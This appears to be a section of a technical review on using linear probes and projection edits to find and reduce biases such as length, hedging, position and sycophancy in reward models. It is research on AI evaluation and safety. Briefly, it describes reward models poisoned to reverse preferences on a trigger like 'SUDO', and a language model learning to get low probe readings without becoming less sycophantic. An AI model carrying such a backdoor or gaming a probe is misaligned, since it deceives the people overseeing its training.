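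**A bias can raise the score on some inputs and lower it on others.** A linear head has the same weights for every prompt, so the reversal must come from the hidden state. With w = (2, 0.1) as before, suppose confident wording shifts h by (0.2, 6) on factual questions and by (−0.8, 6) on questions about the future, where a confident answer looks to the model like poor content. The score rises by 1 on the first kind and falls by 1 on the second. With equally many prompts of each kind, the average shift in h is (−0.3, 6), so the average change in score is −0.6 + 0.6 = 0.

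Projection also fails here. A difference-of-means probe built on the pooled data points along (−0.3, 6), exactly at right angles to w, so projecting it out changes no score. An auditor could conclude that the head doesn't use confident wording, even though that wording moves every score by a full point. The spread of the differences within pairs reveals the problem, and separate probes for the two kinds of question would each have a nonzero w·p. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) describes how parts of the hidden state in vision and language models make signed contributions to the output, which can reinforce or cancel one another. A fixed linear head is a special case of this pattern.

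Fein and colleagues' hedging data show such a reversal. They gave pairs of wrong answers, one hedged and one direct, to a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI. It preferred the hedged answer in 6% of pairs on arithmetic problems, 9% on BigBench and 28% on MMLU, but in 63% on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions. The unweighted average of the four is 26%, which wrongly suggests that the model prefers direct answers on all four sets.

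The *HARVE* experiments by Liu and colleagues also show that an average over all pairs can be near zero even when the effect on some pairs is sizeable. They compared good answers with "hacked" versions of similar length that contained a deliberate flaw, such as missing caveats. Across eight reward models, the average shift in hidden state from the good to the hacked version had a mean cosine of −0.05 with w. For the pairs in which the reward model preferred the hacked version, it was +0.24. This value had to be positive, because a reward model prefers the hacked version only when the shift has a positive dot product with w, so only its size is informative.

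A reward model may use a bias only on inputs that weren't tested. Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models do better when the correct answer comes first or last in a question's list of options. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy differed by 24.3 percentage points on arithmetic problems and by 0.0 on BigBench, so an auditor who tested only BigBench would have reported no position bias. Elazar and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind in BERT. Removing phrase-end information was harmless when the word BERT had to predict was visible, but it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when the word was hidden, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

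No analysis of the tested prompts can rule this out. Access to hidden states helps a little, because an auditor can check whether the attribute shifts h in much the same way on very different prompts. If it does, the linear head must change the score by a similar amount on each of them. This holds only for prompts on which the shift stays the same.

### Why earlier layers need a rerun

This algebra applies only to the hidden state that enters the head. Attention, feed-forward blocks and normalisation sit between a middle layer and the head, and none of them is linear as a whole. An attribute orthogonal to w in layer 10 may align with w by the last layer, or may do so only when the prompt is a factual question. The cosine between a layer-10 probe and w therefore doesn't show whether the score depends on the attribute. To test this, researchers can change the hidden state at layer 10, rerun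 the later layers, and compare the new score with the original. Changing only the last token's hidden state may not be enough, because attention can bring the attribute back from earlier tokens.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ran interventions of this kind on language models. It split activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few learned components. It then altered the features that a probe weighted most heavily and, separately, the features that the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive to. Random features served as controls. Many of the probe's features had little influence on behaviour, while a smaller shared set affected both the probe and the answer.

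Nadaf compared each component's contribution to a reward model's score with the effect of changing that component's output. The final hidden state is the sum of all earlier components' outputs, so multiplying each output by w gives that component's contribution. To measure the effect, he swapped each component's output between a preferred and a rejected response and reran the model. Over 64 components, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In one Skywork pair, the last layer's feed-forward block had the largest contribution, 5.6 points, but swapping its output had almost no effect, while swapping the output of the first layer's feed-forward block moved the score by 30 points.

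The correlations rest on one pair of responses per category, so their exact values mean little. Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, with parallel paths making up for a changed component. This cannot be right for the last block, because only a normalisation step comes after it. That block may add a similar amount to both responses, in which case swapping its outputs changes little. An early layer's direct contribution still doesn't measure its full effect, because it leaves out everything that later layers do with its output.

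### When an unused attribute could still matter

If a reward model never uses an attribute, a language model trained on its scores has no direct incentive to favor or avoid that attribute. The risk is that changing the reward model could make it start using the attribute.

The simplest way to make the score reflect an encoded attribute is to train a new head on the same hidden states. A successful probe is itself such a head, so it proves that one exists. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) observed the equivalent in Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. The hidden states encoded whether a subject was singular or plural before the model's output layer expressed it. Giving an early checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter model the output layer from the end of training raised its accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 80% to 92.5%. Hidden states can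 therefore encode information that the current output layer does not fully use. Extending this result to preference biases in reward models is an inference.

Whether further training would produce such a head depends on the preference labels. Suppose we start with the head w = (2, 0), freeze the transformer, and fine-tune on pairs of equal content in which annotators choose the confident response 60% of the time. The second entry of the hidden state is then on average 6 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 1.2 higher for chosen responses than for rejected ones, so the first training steps give confident wording some weight. If the two kinds of response were only 0.6 apart in that entry, the first updates to its weight would be a tenth as large, and each unit of weight would change the score a tenth as much. The head therefore picks up a clearly encoded attribute quickly. If the labels were split evenly, the average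 update would be zero and the attribute would stay unused. These conclusions follow from the training rule only when the transformer is frozen. Fine-tuning all the layers could move the attribute towards w or erase it.

Repairing a different bias can have the same effect. Suppose a developer projects out a length direction q, which changes the head to w′ = w − (w·q)q. For an attribute direction p that the old head did not use, w·p = 0, but the new weight is

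w′·p = −(w·q)(q·p).

This weight is zero only if the head did not use length either, or if the two directions are at right angles. With w·q = 0.5 and q·p = 0.3, the new weight is −0.15. If the attribute shifts the hidden state by 6 along p, it now lowers the response's score by 0.9 points, where before it had no effect. How often real edits do this has to be measured. One *HARVE* edit, aimed at flaws in legal and policy answers, lowered a reward model's accuracy on a set of hard mathematics comparisons from 36% to 29%. That drop is consistent with such a side effect but does not identify the attribute behind it. Since the edit does not change the transformer, a developer can store the hidden states of counterfactual pairs for other attributes and rescore them with w′ before using the new head.

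## How well do linear probes isolate known biases in current reward models?

Fein and colleagues tested null-space projection on five working reward models. They built a separate probe for each named bias and measured how removing the probe's direction changed the scores.

Three of the models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. They share a training pipeline but start from different language models: Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (Skywork-Llama), Qwen3 8B (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and Qwen3 0.6B (Skywork-Qwen-0.6B). The Allen Institute for AI built the fourth, also from Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth is an older model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, and is built on DeBERTa.

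### One probe for each named bias

Each probe comes from contrasting examples:

| Bias | With the attribute | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A correct solution, rewritten at greater length | The same solution before the rewrite |
| Hedging | "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …" | "The answer is …" |
| Position in a lettered list | The correct answer, placed at one letter | The correct answer, placed at another letter |
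| Position in running text | The correct answer, when the prompt lists it first | The correct answer, when the prompt lists it last |

The researchers used these examples to build difference-of-means probes on the hidden state that enters the reward head, and they projected each direction out in full (α = 1). Most probes used about 500 examples from a question set. A lettered list needs several directions because it has several positions, and these directions overlap. Before projecting them out, the researchers subtracted from each direction whatever it shared with the earlier ones, to avoid removing the same component twice.

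Building a probe of this kind requires choosing an attribute and preparing examples of it. The researchers also detected each of these biases from scores alone, measuring it as a difference in score or accuracy before they projected anything out. So the experiments test whether a probe can locate and reduce a known bias, but not whether it can discover an unknown one.

### Length

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 100 solutions to each arithmetic question in GSM8K. They kept one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length, and used the same model to pad the correct one. They then checked whether each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. A reward model with no length bias would do so equally often for the concise and padded versions.

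| Reward model | Concise: before, after projection | Padded: before, after projection |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5%, 45.8% | 83.7%, 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3%, 78.9% | 67.5%, 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9%, 84.5% | 71.0%, 81.4% |
| Allen Institute | 81.2%, 81.9% | 56.2%, 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama | 75.2%, 75.3% | 67.7%, 69.8% |

DeBERTa's accuracy was 83.7% on padded solutions but 49.5%, about chance, on concise ones, so the higher score reflected padding rather than skill. Projection removed this advantage, leaving accuracy near chance on both.

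The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers curated the training data to avoid a preference for long answers, and the models now undervalue correct solutions that are long. Projection closed most of the gap in three of them, but the gain of 2.1 points for Skywork-Llama was not statistically significant.

The researchers then applied the same probes to RewardBench2, a benchmark that covers safety, reasoning and chat. The rank correlation between DeBERTa's score and response length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. In the other four models it rose from starting values between 0.267 and 0.465, most clearly in the Allen Institute's model, where it went from 0.369 to 0.441. Fein and colleagues regard the increase as correct, since these models penalise padding and projection removes the penalty. The increase also follows from the algebra, because if w·p is negative, removing p adds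 most to the scores of the responses with the highest reading for length.

These correlations pool responses to different prompts, though, and longer responses may also be better, so neither the fall in DeBERTa nor the rise elsewhere shows whether the bias shrank. The arithmetic comparison is stronger evidence because it holds correctness fixed.

Best-of-N selection is closer to how developers use a reward model. For this test, the researchers built new length probes from 293 AlpacaEval prompts, using the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each. On 512 other prompts, also with 64 responses each, the edit reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. In four of the five models, the edited score also selected better responses, as measured by AlpacaEval's length-adjusted win rate. The Allen Institute's model got worse, and the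 responses it selected won 46.2% of comparisons with those selected by its unedited version. Because the probes were built from AlpacaEval prompts, this result doesn't show that a direction learned from arithmetic also works on general instructions.

In a similar test on GSM8K, the average within-prompt correlation with length fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and best-of-N accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole increase came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model's accuracy changed by more than 0.2 points, which is unsurprising because their correlations with length were already close to zero.

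### Hedging and stated confidence

Opening a correct answer with an expression of doubt made the reward models much less likely to score it above an incorrect one. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. After projection, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

Hedging is appropriate when an answer may be wrong, so Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether the reward model itself ranked the correct answer first. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version on 99.7% of the questions it got right and 98.6% of those it got wrong. After projection, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%, so the hedged version now usually scored higher on the questions the model got wrong, but not on those it got right. The same reversal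 appeared in 14 of the 16 combinations of a newer model and a question set.

A plausible explanation is that hedging shifts the hidden state by a large amount on every question and by a smaller amount that depends on whether the answer looks right. A difference-of-means probe would capture the shared shift, and removing it would leave the smaller shift to determine which version scores higher. However, the improvement comes with worse performance on questions the model can answer. It should nearly always prefer the direct version of those answers, but the rate at which it does so falls from 99.7% to 65.4%.

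The hedging probe also worked on RewardBench2, whose responses do not follow a template. In the 257 cases where projection changed the preferred response, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred response 3.29 out of 10 for expressed uncertainty and the old one 2.40.

Removing a whole direction works less reliably for explicit statements of confidence. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to an answer and recorded which ending the reward model scored highest. They computed the rank correlation between that choice and whether the reward model got the question right. A higher correlation means better calibration.

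| Reward model | No projection | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| Allen Institute | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full projection more than doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two models built on Llama, which were better calibrated to begin with. Fein and colleagues suggest that in such models the direction for stated confidence also carries real information about correctness, so removing all of it does harm. A developer would need questions with known answers to choose α, and the right value for one reward model could badly degrade another.

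### Position, and the cost in accuracy

All five models' accuracy depended on the position of the correct answer. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the newer models favoured the first over the last. In lettered lists of arithmetic answers, projection reduced the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 points to 4.3. It reduced Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's only from 17.2 to 16.0, and Skywork-Llama's barely changed, from 7.6 to 7.7.

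Removing position from the hidden state can leave a position bias behind. On the data used to build the probes, projection makes the average score of correct answers the same at every letter. But accuracy depends on how a correct answer's score compares with the scores of the wrong answers to the same question, and a change of position can affect those comparisons differently for different questions.

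None of these edits reduced general accuracy much. Averaged over the five models, accuracy on RewardBench2 was 70.1% before any projection. Removing the hedging direction left it at 70.1%, and removing the length directions, the position directions, or all three kinds together lowered it to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues report that each result is statistically "non-inferior" to the original, but their margin was 5 percentage points, about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. The measured losses are more reassuring than the test, since the largest were about 2 points, for DeBERTa and the Allen Institute's model.

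Accuracy doesn't measure the size of score differences, some of which changed a lot. In one of the Skywork models, removing the hedging direction shrank the average gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. Under the formula e^(βr), this is roughly equivalent to dividing β by four. A developer who switched to the edited model without raising β would get much weaker optimisation towards everything the model rewards, including quality.

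### Agreement with the user

To measure sycophancy, the researchers added a line to the prompt in which the user suggests an answer. They used only questions for which the reward model scored the correct option highest without that line, so ignorance of the answer could not explain a preference for a wrong suggestion.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
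|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Allen Institute | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

DeBERTa agreed with the user about equally often whether the user was right or wrong. Every figure in the right-hand column should be 100%, but Skywork-Qwen-0.6B switched away from a correct choice 16% of the time after the user had endorsed it. The extra line evidently affects the scores in some way unrelated to agreement, which may also partly explain the figures in the left-hand column.

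Fein and colleagues built the probe by contrasting responses that accept the user's suggestion with responses that give another answer. Projecting out the resulting direction reduced harmful agreement, meaning acceptance of a wrong suggestion, in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. It also reduced helpful agreement, meaning acceptance of a correct suggestion on a question the reward model would otherwise get wrong, in 18 of the 20. For Skywork-Qwen-8B on BigBench, harmful agreement fell from 36.5% to 16.0% and helpful agreement from 57.0% to 16.8%. For the Allen Institute's model on arithmetic, projection raised harmful agreement from 75.6% to 88.7% and lowered helpful agreement from 96.3% to 27.6%.

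Some loss of helpful agreement is built into the test, because a reward model that ignored the user's suggestions would avoid the wrong ones but also fail to benefit from the correct ones. But helpful agreement fell much more than harmful agreement, by about 24 percentage points compared with about 6 in a simple average over the 20 combinations.

### Resemblance to particular language models

Lastly, reward models might favour the writing style of a particular language model, whatever the content. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 responses written by 24 language models and computed how probable each response was, per byte of text, under each of ten models, which could include the one that wrote it. Fluent, ordinary prose is probable under any model, so they subtracted the median of the other nine models' values from each model's value. The difference is high when a response is more typical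 of one model than of the others. They then correlated this difference with the reward.

The average absolute correlation between style and reward was small, from 0.08 for the Allen Institute's model to 0.12 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Some individual correlations were larger. Text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored higher under all five reward models, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, while text typical of Gemma-2-9B had a correlation of −0.23 with DeBERTa's score. Squaring the correlations suggests that style is associated with roughly 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average and 14% in the strongest case.

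Reward models did not always favour the style of their own base model. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B correlated slightly negatively with the style of Qwen3-0.6B, and Skywork-Qwen-8B correlated more with Llama 3.1's style (0.17) than with that of Qwen3-8B (0.06).

The correlation between reward scores and resemblance to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's output is weaker evidence of bias than the tests for length and hedging. Nobody rewrote the same answer in two models' styles, so quality may differ along with style. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tends to write good answers, responses that resemble its output may score higher because they are better. The correlation also pools responses to 2,400 prompts, and scores for different prompts are not on a common scale.

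### Is one direction enough?

Fein and colleagues divide biases into "low-complexity" ones that a linear edit can reduce (length, hedging and position) and "high-complexity" ones that it can't (sycophancy and model style). They looked for evidence of this distinction in the hidden states using iterative null-space projection, a method from *Null It Out* (2020) that Elazar and colleagues applied to BERT. The method repeatedly trains a classifier and projects out its direction, because several directions may each carry part of an attribute, and a classifier can often still detect the attribute after one round.

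The researchers used logistic classifiers on the final hidden states and compared their AUC before and after removing one direction. The ranges below cover the five reward models.

| What the classifier separates | AUC before | AUC after one removal |
|---|---|---|
| Padded from concise solutions | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged from direct answers | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Positions of the correct answer | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
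| Agreement with wrong from agreement with correct suggestions | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Model styles | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

Linear probes isolate hedging best. A classifier could detect it well in every model, and removing one direction reduced the classifier to little better than chance. Length mostly follows the same pattern, except in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, where the AUC was still 0.77 after removing one direction. Fein and colleagues conclude that this small model encodes length along several directions.

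The signal that remains after projecting out a probe's direction might instead reflect the choice of classifier. Suppose padding raises the average hidden state by 2 in each of two entries, and responses scatter around the averages with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the first entry and 2 in the second. A logistic classifier relies almost entirely on the less noisy first entry and separates the two groups almost perfectly. Projecting out its direction leaves the second entry, which still gives an AUC of Φ(2 / (2√2)), or about 0.76. A difference-of-means probe points along (1, 1). Projecting that out leaves only the difference between the two entries, which has the same average in both groups, so the AUC drops to 0.5.

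Removing the difference-of-means direction always makes the two groups' averages equal on the data used to compute it, but removing a logistic direction may not. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared the two approaches for removing gender information from word vectors. A single projection along the difference of means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of iterative projection, and it changed the rest of the space less. So the 0.77 doesn't show that the length probe used on the scores left length readable, because that probe used the difference of means.

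Unlike in the rows above, the two classes in the agreement row are agreement with a wrong suggestion and agreement with a correct one. An AUC near 0.5 therefore means that a linear classifier can hardly tell harmful agreement from helpful agreement, not that agreement itself is hard to detect. This fits the projection result, because a direction shared by both kinds of agreement can't be removed for only one of them. The AUC of 0.38 after removal, for the Allen Institute's model, probably means little. Fein and colleagues take values below 0.5 as consistent with redundant encoding, but a classifier with no signal to learn from can also score below 0.5.

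Model style doesn't fit the proposed division. In four of the five models, its AUC fell to about 0.53 after one removal, as low as the AUCs for hedging and position. Before the removal, its AUC was lower than those for most of the simple biases, though position's was lower still in DeBERTa and Skywork-Llama. Fein and colleagues argue that a linear probe can't correct a preference for style because style is entangled with content and depends on the prompt. They may be right, but unlike with sycophancy, they don't report trying to project style out of the scores.

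### Choosing the edit for each dataset

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu et al., September 2026) applies the same kind of edit to the head's weights and treats the direction, the strength and the choice of attribute as separate problems. It covers seven attributes named in advance: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

Its direction for an attribute is the covariance between the hidden state h and a learned detector z for that attribute, over ordinary responses. This is closer to a difference-of-means probe than it looks. If z were simply 1 for responses with the attribute and 0 for the others, and a share q of responses had it, then

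Cov(h, z) = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average hidden states with and without the attribute. The covariance would then point along the difference of means, and an edit at full strength would change score differences exactly as projection does. In practice z varies continuously, and ordinary responses differ in more than the attribute, whereas Fein and colleagues' length and hedging pairs hold the answer fixed. *HARVE*, the earlier edit by Liu and colleagues, departs further from a neutral contrast: it averages only over pairs in which the flawed response had already fooled the reward model.

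For each attribute, the method uses the edit strength that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than 2 percentage points. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes without using preference labels and combines up to four edits.

Liu and colleagues tested five reward models that were not in the earlier experiments. The benchmarks contain pairs in which a superficial attribute competes with quality.

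| Benchmark | Original accuracy | One edit | Up to four edits | Fine-tuning on augmented data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 58.7% | 60.8% | 56.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 48.5% | 50.8% | 37.6% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 73.0% | 73.9% | 71.6% |

Editing one layer worked better on average than fine-tuning the whole model, although fine-tuning did better on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models.

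The large gain on Arena-StyleConflict is hard to interpret because the benchmark consists of 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response and the longer one had at least as much formatting. A rule that always chose the shorter response would score 100%, so higher accuracy can mean either that the edit removed a preference for length or that it created a preference for brevity. For one reward model, the chosen length edit had a strength of 1.5, beyond the point at which the covariance with the attribute reaches zero. RM-Bench-Hard has a similar weakness because the preferred response always has the plainer style. With the strength fixed at 1 and no accuracy limit, GRM-8B gained 22.8 points on RM-Bench-Hard, compared with 9.2 at the calibrated strength. The limit on lost accuracy therefore keeps the method from simply reversing the bias.

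The learned detector has its own direction, which it uses to reconstruct hidden states. Editing the head along that direction raised accuracy by only about half a point on each benchmark, compared with 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points for the covariance direction. This matters for probes because a component can track an attribute reasonably well and still supply a poor direction for removing that attribute's effect on the score.

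The two sets of results on sycophancy agree only in part. Applying the sycophancy edit everywhere raised accuracy on all three benchmarks for three of the five reward models, by as much as 11.5 points, but lowered it on all three for the one built on Mistral 7B. The 11.5-point gain came on Arena-StyleConflict, whose pairs are selected by length and formatting, and the sycophancy direction probably overlaps with those attributes. Fein and colleagues also found that projection destroys helpful agreement, which none of the three benchmarks measures.

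The edits also changed how trained language models behaved. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small models against the Mistral-based reward model, with either its original head or up to four edits. Claude Sonnet 5 judged their answers to 100 new prompts.

| Language model | Training | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessarily verbose | Sycophantic | Mean words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
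| Qwen3-4B | None | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original head | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited head | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original head | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited head | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The reduction in verbosity is substantial. The differences in sycophancy are only four and eight answers out of 100, too small to be confident about. The same judge also rated each answer for unsupported confidence, but the published results omit those ratings. They would have been useful because Lamparth and colleagues identify expressed confidence and sycophancy as the attributes most likely to shift when a developer corrects for length.

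## Do probes find anything that the score misses?

A probe is worth the extra work in an audit only if it reveals something that tests of the score miss. The cleanest way to find out would be to plant a bias by training one reward model on preference labels that favour, for example, confident wording, and another on labels that don't. Researchers would then compare how well hidden states and scores reveal the planted bias on the same held-out responses. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have done this, though two papers each do part of it.

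*Alignment Tampering* (2026) trained reward models on preference data biased towards responses that contain the word "AI". These models favoured such responses in 62.6% to 96.8% of comparisons, compared with 12.9% to 30.3% for four reward models from other developers. A strong planted bias is therefore easy to see in the score, at least for an auditor who knows which word to test.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that reverse their preference between two responses after a change that preserves the responses' meaning. Some of these models had learned from poisoned training data to reverse their preference whenever the prompt contained a trigger such as "SUDO". The paper tests whether a small neural network can recognise the reversed pairs from raw hidden states or from the features of a sparse autoencoder. It describes the difference between reversed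 pairs and other pairs as "nearly invisible in raw hidden states" but clear in the sparse features.

That finding is weaker evidence about ordinary probes than it seems, because the network's input was the absolute difference between the two responses' hidden states, averaged over tokens. A trigger in the prompt affects both responses, so much of its effect may cancel in the difference, and a probe on single responses might find it easily. The score also couldn't serve as a comparison, because one can't tell that two scores are in the wrong order without already knowing which response is better.

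### A sycophancy penalty from inside UltraRM

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used a probe to change what the reward model UltraRM rewards. UltraRM has 13 billion parameters, and its developers trained it from Llama 2 on human and synthetic preferences. The probe is a single linear layer that takes hidden states from layer 16 and returns a sycophancy score S, which is positive for sycophantic responses.

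The probe's dataset had only 398 labelled examples, a fifth of them held out for testing. They included opinion questions, film reviews whose sentiment the user had misjudged, open questions that invite flattery, and feedback on poems that the user liked or disliked. The probe classified 94% of the held-out examples correctly.

Papadatos and Freedman then replaced the original reward R with

R − λS.

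They chose λ so that, across 32 responses to the same poem, λS varied three-quarters as much as R on average. For instance, if R had a standard deviation of 2 and S had one of 3, λ would be 0.5. A flattering comment with R = 4 and S = 3 would then get 2.5, and a neutral one with R = 3.5 and S = −1 would get 4, so the neutral comment would win.

To test the combined reward, the researchers asked the language model OpenChat-3.5 for feedback on 300 poems and selected the best of up to 32 responses. The user said "I really like the poem", "I really dislike the poem" or nothing about it. GPT-4 judged how often the feedback was more positive with each opinion than without one. The difference between the two rates is the positivity gap, which would be near zero for a model that ignored the user's opinion. The language model Starling-LM gave more positive feedback 70% of the time when the user liked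 the poem and 7% when the user disliked it, a gap of 63 percentage points.

Selecting feedback by R alone widened the gap as the number of candidates grew, whereas selecting it by R − λS narrowed the gap. UltraRM's hidden states therefore encoded a distinction that its score did not penalise.

An auditor could have found this bias without access to hidden states, because the widening gap was measured from the scores alone. The probe added a measure of sycophancy for each response, which the researchers could subtract from the score.

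Nor does the result show where the distinction got lost. The probe used layer 16 and, for open-ended feedback, averaged over the whole response, whereas the reward head uses the last layer at the last token. Later layers may have dropped the information, or the head may have ignored it. If a probe with direction v took the same vector as the head, the combined reward would be

(w − λv)·h + constant,

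which is just a new reward head. Unlike null-space projection, subtracting λS adds a penalty even if the original head gave v no weight.

Results for a second reward model, Starling-RM, fit this. It has 7 billion parameters and was trained only on synthetic preferences. Selecting feedback on 100 poems by Starling-RM's original score already reduced the positivity gap, and the combined reward reduced it further. So the penalty can lower sycophancy even in a reward model that doesn't encourage it. UltraRM's bias is therefore no evidence about reward models in general, and Papadatos and Freedman note that these results contradict an earlier finding that optimisation increases sycophancy.

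It is less certain what the probe detects. In its poem examples, the sycophantic feedback is positive for users who like the poem and negative for users who dislike it, while the other feedback is always neutral. A probe that reacted only to strong sentiment, positive or negative, would fit these examples. Penalising strong sentiment, whatever the user had said, would also narrow the positivity gap. However, the probe gave higher readings to sycophantic answers on political questions, a type absent from its training data. Fein and colleagues had difficulty separating agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with correct ones. That is compatible with the probe's 94% accuracy, because most of Papadatos and Freedman's examples don't depend on this distinction.

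The test also applied little optimisation pressure, since picking the best of 32 responses leaves the language model unchanged. A probe that works in this test could still fail when used in training. In *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on arithmetic puzzles. A linear probe on its hidden states separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUC of 0.982, but adding that probe to the reward made performance collapse. This failure may not carry over to a sycophancy probe, which would read the hidden states of a separate, fixed reward model rather than those of the language model being trained. But the language model could still learn to write text that gets a low reading from the probe without becoming less sycophantic.

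### What six probes add to pairwise accuracy

A reward model's accuracy on preference pairs doesn't show why it scored one response higher, because the two responses usually differ in several ways. If the preferred answer is both more correct and shorter, the model may have scored it higher for its correctness, its brevity, or both. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, try to separate these possibilities with MRMBench, a benchmark of six probing tasks covering harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

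For each task, Huo and colleagues freeze the reward model and fit a linear classifier to its final hidden state, using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses. They then test it on about 1,000 others. Each task has an easy version with two labels and a hard version with three. The table gives accuracy on four of the easy tasks for three reward models, each followed by the nearest baseline model they tested.

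| Model | Harmlessness | Correctness | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-Llama-3.1-8B | 90.9% | 72.6% | 91.1% | 82.2% |
| Baseline: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.4% | 69.4% | 89.1% | 79.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 67.3% | 74.5% | 90.9% | 81.2% |
| Baseline: Mistral-7B-Instruct | 68.6% | 62.5% | 85.2% | 72.0% |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5% | 74.5% | 90.9% | 82.2% |
| Baseline: Gemma-2-2B | 68.7% | 58.8% | 88.4% | 74.2% |

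A profile like this can expose a weakness that an overall accuracy would hide. For example, RM-Gemma-2B does far better than its baseline on correctness but far worse on harmlessness. No reward model ranks near the top on all six tasks.

Some of the figures look suspicious, though. Five reward models of different sizes and families have exactly 90.9% accuracy on complexity. A classifier that always chose the same label would produce this result if 90.9% of the test responses had that label. Huo and colleagues merged the original ratings to balance the classes, which split helpfulness 42% to 58%, but complexity may have stayed very uneven. RM-Gemma-2B and UltraRM also have the same harmlessness figure, 54.5%, so those two classifiers may not have learned the task. An AUC close to 0.5 would confirm this.

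The benchmark's main attraction is its link to the language models that come out of training. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models from two Llama models, using between 50,000 and 400,000 preference examples. They used each one to train the same language model by reinforcement learning and measured how often the result beat the starting model. On each of the six dimensions, the correlation between probe accuracy on the hard version and the win rate was above 0.8. For overall quality, they compared MRMBench with two benchmarks of pairwise accuracy:

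| Benchmark | Correlation with win rate after training |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.34 |
| RM-Bench | 0.78 |
| MRMBench | 0.89 |
| MRMBench and RM-Bench combined | 0.92 |

Ten reward models are too few to rank the benchmarks with confidence. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.97 for MRMBench and from 0.30 to 0.95 for RM-Bench. The models also differ only in their starting model and amount of data, so any measure that improves with more data would correlate with the win rate.

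MRMBench also can't replace tests of the score, because it doesn't use the reward head. Multiplying the head's weights, w, by −1 would reverse a reward model's ranking of every pair but leave its MRMBench accuracy the same. MRMBench therefore wouldn't detect a bias that came from those weights. High accuracy on the verbosity task also doesn't show whether verbosity raises the score, lowers it or has no effect. Probe accuracy could still predict the results of training here because Huo and colleagues trained all ten reward models, heads included, in the same way.

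In another experiment, Huo and colleagues used hidden states to decide when to trust the score. They grouped the hidden states of labelled responses into clusters for each dimension and, during reinforcement learning, measured how far each new response was from the nearest cluster centre. They excluded responses beyond a threshold distance from the update. The resulting language model had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they dropped the same number of responses at random. These win rates come from one random seed, but the method beat ordinary training at all five thresholds they tried.

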